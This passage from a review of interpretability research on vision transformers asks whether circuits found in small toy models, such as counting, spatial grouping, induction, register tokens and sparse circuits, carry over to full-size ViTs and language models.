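Linear probes have a different weakness, in that they can find information the network never uses. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared probes with activation patching in a ViT that counts objects. The dataset was small, but the model was a full-size ViT-B/32 with 12 layers, pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on 750 synthetic images containing one to ten black shapes. They held out another 250 images for testing. The shapes were squares covering one patch and rectangles covering three, so every patch was either entirely black or empty. The model reached 100% accuracy on both training and test images. Huang and Chang adapted their patching code from Prisma.

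The basic experiment used two images, one with a square and a rectangle and the other with only the square. In early layers, copying the rectangle's activations into the one-object run changed the answer from 1 to 2, as expected. In middle layers, copying the square's activation did the same, even though the one-object image already contained the square. By that depth, the square's token had attended to the rest of the two-object image and picked up something about the count. Patching the CLS token changed the answer only in the last layers.

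The probes gave nearly the opposite picture of where the count was:

| Token | Probe accuracy for the count | Where patching changes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Object patch | Low in early layers, rising in the middle, above 90% only in the final layers | Early and middle layers |
| CLS token | Above 90% by the middle layers | Final layers |

An object patch in the final layers thus still contains a count that the model no longer uses. A researcher who used only the probe would probably have looked for the counting mechanism in the wrong place.

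Tests on images with more objects show that the middle-layer tokens carry an imprecise count. In one case, the source image had a rectangle and three squares, and the destination had only the rectangle. Copying the rectangle's token at layers 6 to 8 (numbering from 0) raised the answer from 1 to 2. Also copying one square's token raised it to 3 at layers 6 and 7, but adding a second square's token never produced 4. Perhaps each token contributes part of the evidence for a higher count, and the unpatched tokens pull the answer back down.

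Huang and Chang suggest that attention moves count information from the object patches to the CLS token in the middle layers, and that this transfer is complete by the end of the network. They call this account preliminary. They saw the same general pattern in 20 image pairs, but they tested only one trained checkpoint and didn't identify which heads do the counting. Their account is a good guide to where to look for a circuit, which might be easier to find in a small counting model.

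### Learning which patches belong together

The oldest result of this kind predates Prisma. In a trained ViT, nearby patches have similar position embeddings. In *Vision Transformers provably learn spatial structure*, Jelassi, Sander and Li (2022) explained why minimising a classification loss leads to this spatial structure in a one-layer, one-head model trained on a small synthetic dataset.

In Jelassi and colleagues' data, the patches fall into fixed groups of equal size, and each image has a label of +1 or −1. In each image, every patch in one randomly chosen group shows the same feature, with the sign of the label. Patches in other groups occasionally show the feature with a random sign. They outnumber the patches in the chosen group, so adding up the whole image doesn't reliably give the label. Jelassi and colleagues proved that any model which passes a single weighted sum of the patches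 through a function misclassifies at least one image in eight.

They simplified attention by making it depend only on position. Where ordinary attention compares what two patches contain, theirs uses a trainable score $A_{i,j}$ for each pair of positions, which is the same for every image. With $S_{i,j}$ for the scores after the softmax, the model is

$$F(\mathbf{X}) = \sum_{i=1}^{D}\sigma\Big(D\sum_{j=1}^{D} S_{i,j}\,\langle\mathbf{v},\mathbf{X}_j\rangle\Big)$$

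Here $D$ is the number of patches, $\mathbf{v}$ is a learned feature detector, and $\sigma$ is mainly an odd power, such as a cube. The power gives more weight to patches that agree within a group. Ignoring constants, four agreeing patches in one group contribute $4^3 = 64$, while eight patches of the opposite sign, each in a different group, contribute only −8 in total. This works only if attention groups the right patches.

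Jelassi and colleagues proved that gradient descent finds such a solution, in which each position gives its highest attention scores to exactly the members of its own group. In the idealised version of the problem, symmetry reduces training to changes in three numbers: the strength of the feature detector, the attention score within groups and the score between groups. The detector grows first, until the strays prevent further progress. The within-group score then rises much faster than the between-group score, after which the detector can grow again. The three numbers resemble the three dimensions that make up the induction head in the analysis by Muşat and colleagues.

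Jelassi and colleagues also proved that a one-layer transformer can classify almost perfectly without learning the groups, with each patch's most similar position embeddings all lying outside its group. And when they trained a one-layer ViT on pure random noise labelled by a small convolutional network, it reached a low error without learning the spatial pattern behind the labels. As with the patch maps, several internal solutions fit the task, and the data and the training process determine which one appears.

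Learning the groups has a practical advantage when a new dataset has the same groups but a different feature. The model can keep its attention fixed and learn the new feature from very few examples. The number it needs grows only as a power of $\log D$, compared with a power of $D$ for an algorithm that isn't given the groups.

The theory leaves out attention that depends on image content, so Jelassi and colleagues tested how much this matters in larger models. On ImageNet, a 12-layer ViT-Tiny with position-only attention reached 68.9% accuracy, compared with 71.9% for the ordinary version. They also trained a seven-layer ViT on small photographs, with the 2 × 2-pixel blocks of every image shuffled in the same way. The shuffle didn't reduce its accuracy. Its position embeddings looked disordered, but the neighbourhoods reappeared when they reversed the shuffle.

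### Is there an induction head for vision?

Grouping patches by position is still far simpler than an induction head, which matches repeated content and copies what came next. In a text sequence "A B … A", the causal mask stops the first A from attending to the B that follows, so only B's token can record that the two occurred together. In a ViT, the first A can attend to its neighbour B and record the pair itself, and a second A could then find the first one directly. "Next" is also ambiguous in an image, since a patch in the middle has eight neighbours. And a classifier, unlike a language model, isn't trained to predict what comes next to a given input element.

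So even if vision has something like induction, a test designed for text could miss it. Such a mechanism seems more likely to appear in a model that fills in hidden patches, because copying from an earlier repeat would help to complete a striped or tiled pattern. Joseph notes that some vision models generate images one token at a time, with the same architecture as a language model, and the usual definition of induction would still make sense for those. Another of Joseph's open problems is to give an ordinary ViT one-way attention and see how the flow of information changes.

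*ViT Prisma* (Joseph, 2023), the early package description, gives a training example that uses a synthetic dataset called InductionDataset, which has its own configuration file. But the seventeen toy models in Prisma's later release were all trained on ImageNet or dSprites, and I found no results from InductionDataset.

In 2025, someone training SAEs for Prisma informally hypothesised that ViTs have "composition circuits" instead. An early head would attend to a patch's neighbours in several directions, much as the first head of an induction circuit attends to the previous token. A later head would combine their features at the central patch. If the patches around a grasshopper's head contained "green, long diagonal" and "green, sideways U", the central token would end up with both, and an MLP could recognise the combination.

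The only evidence so far is the attention grids for a single picture of a vehicle, in which early heads mostly attend to nearby patches and heads from about layer 8 or 9 attend across the image. The proposer acknowledges that this shift from local to global attention is necessary for the hypothesis but doesn't establish it. It also isn't clear what the second head would do, since a head that attends to neighbouring patches already moves information from them to the centre. The proposal doesn't involve matching repeated content, so a composition circuit would be closer to a convolution than to induction.

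### Features that move during training

The closest work to a study of training dynamics in toy vision transformers used a larger model. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) trained a ViT-Tiny with 12 layers, 12 heads and a width of 192. This model is narrower than ViT-Base but isn't a toy, and its training datasets weren't small either. One run used all of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and reached 72.55% accuracy. The other used about 77,000 training images in ten broad categories.

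Järve and colleagues trained a separate 960-feature SAE on the CLS token's activations for each layer at each sampled checkpoint. They then matched features across layers and checkpoints by comparing which images activated them. A feature "migrates" if the layer where it is easiest to detect shifts by more than one layer during training.

Features migrated mostly towards earlier layers, and mostly early in training. In the most affected parts of the network, they shifted by about 2.5 layers on average. No more than about 4% of the features from any one layer and checkpoint moved to deeper layers. Deep layers settled sooner than shallow ones. Features also became more specific. In a sample from several layers, 70 of 825 features responded mainly to one class after the first epoch (one pass through the training data), compared with 461 of 1,406 at the end of training.

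The network may first compute a feature in its deep layers and, later in training, learn to compute it in earlier ones. But the method tracks where a feature is detectable, which can differ from where the network uses it, as the counting model showed. Patching the same feature at several checkpoints would help distinguish the two. Järve and colleagues also didn't repeat the training with other random seeds, and changing the seed made a large difference to the patch maps in Schaffer and colleagues' small models.

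## Do findings from toy vision transformers hold in full-size models?

A mechanism transfers if it also exists in a full-size model and does the same job there. No one has published a circuit from Prisma's toy models, so the evidence has to come from other small models, full-size ViTs and language models.

Transfer can fail in three ways. A toy model may lack a mechanism that develops only in larger models or with more training data. It may solve the same task by a different method than a full-size model uses. Finally, much of the case for toy models relies on results from language models, some of which may not hold for images.

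### Local attention takes a lot of data

*Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) measured how far across an image each attention head attends, by averaging the distance between a patch and the patches it attends to, weighted by attention, over 5,000 images. In ViTs trained on JFT-300M, a Google collection of about 300 million images, the lowest layers had both local and global heads, while the highest layers had only global ones. But two large models trained on ImageNet alone (about 1.3 million images), ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14, didn't learn to attend locally in their early layers, and they were also much less accurate.

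The effect appears in smaller models too. In *ViT-P*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2022) pretrained the 12-layer ViT-B on datasets of different sizes and found that models trained on less data had fewer local heads. Even after pretraining on ImageNet, the first two layers had none. The pattern persisted with longer training, so underfitting doesn't explain it.

Chen and colleagues then tried giving the network local attention at the start. Before the softmax, they added a bias $B$ to the attention scores:

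$$\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}} + B\Big)V$$

$B$ is 0 inside a window around each patch and −100 outside it, which suppresses distant attention almost completely. The heads in a layer had windows ranging from 3 × 3 patches to the whole image, and the penalty decayed almost to zero over training. On CIFAR-100, which has only 50,000 training images, this raised accuracy by up to four points, or about seven when the bias also depended on relative position. The trained network still had more local heads than an ordinary ViT. So a ViT can benefit from local heads but fail to learn them when data is scarce.

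This matters for Prisma's ImageNet toy models because they learned only from ImageNet. If a first-layer head in one of them attends to the whole image, that may reflect a shortage of data rather than anything general about vision. But a model with one to four layers may need less data than ViT-B does, and none of these experiments tested models that small.

The closest in size is a six-layer model with 9.6 million parameters. Zhu, Chen and Yang (2023) trained it from scratch on three sets of 32 × 32-pixel images in *Understanding Why ViT Trains Badly on Small Datasets*. They compared its layers with those of a convolutional network by scoring how similarly two layers represent the same images. In models trained on JFT-300M, Raghu and colleagues had found that the lower half of the convolutional network clearly resembled about the lowest quarter of the ViT. In the six-layer model, this pattern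 disappeared on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but partly survived on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that SVHN is simple enough for a ViT to learn local structure from it. But SVHN is also much larger, with 600,000 images by their count, so the amount of data could be the reason instead. They also compared their six-layer model with published results for much bigger ones, so the effects of data and model size are hard to separate.

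### Register tokens may need depth as well

Some full-size ViTs have a mechanism that a toy may be too shallow to contain. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that around 2% of patch tokens have vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest. These high-norm tokens mostly sit on uniform background. A linear classifier could recover a normal token's position 41.7% of the time, but a high-norm token's only 22.8% of the time. But high-norm tokens were much better for identifying the whole image. On a dataset of aircraft types, a single high-norm token gave 79.1% accuracy, compared with 17.1% for a normal token.

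Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network reuses uninformative patches to store information about the whole image. When they added "register" tokens to the input for this purpose, the high-norm patches disappeared.

In DINOv2, the successor to DINO, Darcet and colleagues saw high-norm tokens only in the three largest of six sizes, and only after a third of training. In the 40-layer version, the tokens began to stand out around layer 15. The researchers also saw high-norm tokens in the base-size versions of OpenCLIP and DeiT-III, so the training method matters as well as model size.

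In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) extended this to smaller models. They found high-norm tokens in the small version of DeiT-III but not in the small or base versions of DINOv2. The base version of OpenCLIP had at least as many as the much larger "huge" version. One DINOv2 model's attention map also had spurious bright patches whose vectors had normal length, so an odd attention map isn't enough to identify a register.

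In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) traced the high-norm tokens in OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16 to fewer than ten MLP neurons. The high norms appear after the MLP in layer 6. To test the neurons' role, they copied each neuron's highest activation to a chosen patch and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The high norm moved to the chosen patch, and so did the CLS token's attention. They could also move the high norm to an added blank token with no loss of accuracy. But when they set the neurons to zero everywhere, zero-shot ImageNet performance fell by about 20%, so the network depends on having some token to hold these activations.

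An attention-only toy can't have this mechanism in the same form, because it has no MLP neurons. A four-layer toy with MLPs could have it in principle, but in OpenCLIP the tokens appear only at a depth that the toy doesn't reach. A researcher who had studied only toys would probably not expect a patch of blank sky to hold a summary of the whole image. Researchers also found the neurons without using a toy model.

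### The same task, solved differently

Even when a toy and a full-size model both succeed at a task, they may use different mechanisms. The clearest example is a text task called indirect object identification, in which a model reads text such as "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) explained in *Interpretability in the Wild* how GPT-2 Small does this with a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes, but said that gaps remained in their account.

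The one-layer, two-head model in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* solves a symbolic version of the task. Its vocabulary is six names and two markers, and each token's vector has only eight dimensions. An input consists of two different names, a repeat of one of them and a marker, and the model should output the name that wasn't repeated. If $\mathbf{e}_c$ and $\mathbf{e}_w$ are the directions for the correct and wrong names, an idealised version of the mechanism is

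$$\underbrace{(\mathbf{e}_c + \mathbf{e}_w)}_{\text{head 0}} + \underbrace{(\mathbf{e}_c - \mathbf{e}_w)}_{\text{head 1}} = 2\,\mathbf{e}_c$$

Head 0 promotes both names. Head 1 promotes the correct name and suppresses the other, so the two heads' effects on the wrong name cancel. This division is only approximate in the real heads, because head 1 also has a component in the direction of the sum. With only one head, the model gives each name a probability of about 50%.

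No one could predict GPT-2's 26 heads from the toy's two-head solution. The paper suggests that circuits in large models may be overly complex because those models learn many tasks at once. That could be part of the reason, but the two tasks are also very different. GPT-2 has to find the names in ordinary English, whereas the toy's only inputs are 60 sequences, all of which were in every training batch. Its perfect accuracy therefore doesn't show that it could handle a new name or a longer sentence.

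A second toy model, with two layers of one head each, solves the same symbolic task by passing information from the first layer to the second. In the preprint, removing the first layer's output from the second layer's queries or values eliminated nearly all of the accuracy, while removing it from the keys reduced it by about 27%. The abstract of the version published in July 2026 describes the interaction as mainly between queries and keys. Even toy models can therefore solve the same task with different mechanisms, and describing a model with an eight-dimensional residual stream can take more than one attempt.

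The same problem could easily arise with dSprites. A toy model that distinguishes three shapes on an empty background might rely on a shortcut, such as counting the patches that contain a straight edge, which would be useless on photographs.

### Induction heads are the best case for transfer

Induction heads are the strongest evidence that toy models can teach us about large ones. Researchers first found these heads in two-layer attention-only models. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues then looked for them in 34 language models of different sizes over the course of training (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022). The larger models were too complicated for the weight-level analysis that had worked on the toy models, so the researchers identified the heads by behaviour. They gave each model a repeated sequence of random tokens and checked whether a head attended to the token that had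 followed the current one the first time, and whether it raised that token's logit.

Olsson and colleagues found that in every model they studied with more than one layer, induction heads formed early in training, just as the model became much better at using context. When they changed the architecture to alter when induction heads could form, the timing of the improvement changed too. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning. In large models with MLPs, however, the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning was only correlational. They argued that because the measurements change smoothly with model size, the simplest explanation is that the mechanism stays the same.

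Later work supports only part of this. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. A function-vector head's output encodes the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate, such as giving a word's opposite. They replaced selected heads' outputs with averages and measured how well the model still performed new tasks from ten examples.

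Induction heads and function-vector heads behave somewhat alike, so removing the top induction heads can also remove some function-vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt avoided removing the strongest function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters did about as much damage as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still did serious damage. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

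The disagreement is partly about what to measure. Olsson and colleagues defined in-context learning as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads do matter more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the difference shrinks with scale.

Induction heads exist in large models, but they do less there than the small models suggested. The small models may still have revealed an early stage of the later mechanism. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads start out as induction heads during training, but they found none that changed in the other direction. They speculate that the simpler induction mechanism helps the network learn the more complex function-vector one.

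### Sparse weights in text and in vision

Sparsity has also shown promise in small language models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they found the smallest circuit that reached a given loss. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those of a dense model equally good at predicting code. The circuit for closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark had 12 nodes and nine edges.

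One of the circuits led to a finding that did transfer. The circuit measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over the whole context, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a longer list would dilute the signal and cause errors. It did, and longer lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. But sparse models are very inefficient to train, and Gao and colleagues haven't been able to scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable.

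*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether deleting weights from an existing ViT brings the same benefit in vision. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights from DeiT-III, a 12-layer classifier, and retrained the rest to recover accuracy. For each of 100 classes, Zhang then looked for the smallest set of nodes, or circuit, that could reproduce the model's own decisions about that class with every other node fixed at its average. Because a less accurate circuit can be smaller, Zhang compared circuits that matched their models' decisions equally well.

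In the original model, a class circuit contained 15.0% of the 74,160 nodes on average, or about 11,000. In the main pruned models, the circuits were 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points larger. These circuits contained far fewer weights, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the model. Fine-tuning without pruning also made the circuits slightly larger, so part of the increase came from the extra training.

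This doesn't contradict the result for language models. Gao and colleagues trained their models to be sparse, so the networks had to learn computations that need few connections. Zhang started with a network that had already learned a dense solution and removed the weights it needed least. One study also counted edges while the other counted nodes, and recognising an alligator is harder than matching a quotation mark. Zhang shows that pruning a trained ViT is not enough to make it simple. Training a ViT to be sparse might still give small circuits, and testing this on a toy model would take little compute.

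### Are toys still needed?

Toys would matter less if researchers could find circuits directly in the models people use, and since 2025 they have begun to. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, introduced a method called Vi-CD, which treats attention heads and MLPs as nodes and the connections between them through the residual stream as edges. It works as follows:

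1. Take images of one class, such as zebras, and make a copy of each with the animal removed and the background filled in.
2. For one edge at a time, replace what it carries with the corresponding activation from the zebra-free copy.
3. If the zebra logit barely changes, leave that edge out of the circuit. Otherwise, keep it.

The circuits Vi-CD found in ViT-B classified images of their own class almost perfectly with fewer than 10% of the model's roughly 2,000 edges, as the paper defines them. The best competing method, which Żukowska and colleagues adapted from language models using Prisma, needed about ten times as many edges for similar accuracy. In OpenCLIP, they used Vi-CD to find the circuits that let misleading text fool the model, then suppressed the relevant activations. This cut the success rate of attacks with large text from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on normal images fell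 from 57.0% to 55.8%.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) takes a different approach. It uses SAE features as nodes, averages each feature over all patches, and links features in neighbouring layers according to their estimated effect on the prediction. It scores a circuit $C$ by

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit of the target class relative to the average class, $G$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the model with nothing kept. A score of 100% means that the circuit fully accounts for the logit. These scores are averages over circuits of different sizes:

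| Model | SAE features | Individual neurons | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT | 94.1% | 61.4% | 30.2% |
| DINOv2 | 85.1% | 42.8% | 27.5% |
| CLIP | 82.3% | 32.4% | 27.0% |

With only the top three features per layer, the circuits are small enough to read. For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the main features are green colour in layers 0 to 5, round shapes from layer 6, round fruits by layer 8, and Granny Smiths specifically from layer 9. A similar circuit for freight cars included a feature for graffiti, a misleading cue. Removing that feature, and similar features for six other classes, made the model better at distinguishing real examples of each class from images with only the misleading cue, and hardly changed its ImageNet accuracy.

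One of its circuits is also encouraging for work on toy models. Colour-contrast features in layer 0 feed a line detector in layer 1, then a curve detector in layer 2 and a more complex one in layer 3. Earlier researchers had found much the same sequence in InceptionV1, a convolutional network, so the mechanism seems to occur in very different architectures. It fits within four layers, the depth of the largest Prisma toys.

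Neither method explains a model as completely as the algebra for a one-layer attention-only model does. In Vi-CD, an entire MLP is a single node, so the circuit shows which parts are connected but not what they compute. The residual replacement model skips over attention and MLPs, and its paper acknowledges that it doesn't explain what they do. The method also relies on SAEs, which in CLIP can have hundreds of features active on each patch.

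Such a circuit is also hard to verify. When Żukowska and colleagues reran Vi-CD on different images of the same class, two circuits shared 60% to 80% of their edges. They think the model contains several overlapping circuits that can do the same job, and that the method produces a distribution of plausible circuits. Noise in the method could also explain the differences. Nobody knows which circuits ViT-B really uses, so these explanations are difficult to tell apart.

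A toy model can give researchers a known correct answer to check an interpretability method against. For example, a researcher could run a circuit-finding method on a network like Schaffer and colleagues' hand-built transformer and count how many real connections the method finds and how many it reports incorrectly. With synthetic images, the researcher also knows where the object is and which features determine the label.

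Toy models are also cheap to retrain, which matters because a finding such as the direction of a patch map can depend on the random seed. Training CLIP hundreds of times to check for this would be extremely expensive, so most studies of full-size models describe one or two trained networks and can't show which findings depend on chance. Vi-CD must also test every edge separately, so it is slow on large models and impractical to repeat at hundreds of checkpoints.

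A method that works on a toy may still fail on a full-size model. For example, a method that treats background patches as irrelevant could pass every test on toys without register tokens but fail on OpenCLIP, where those patches may hold information about the whole image.
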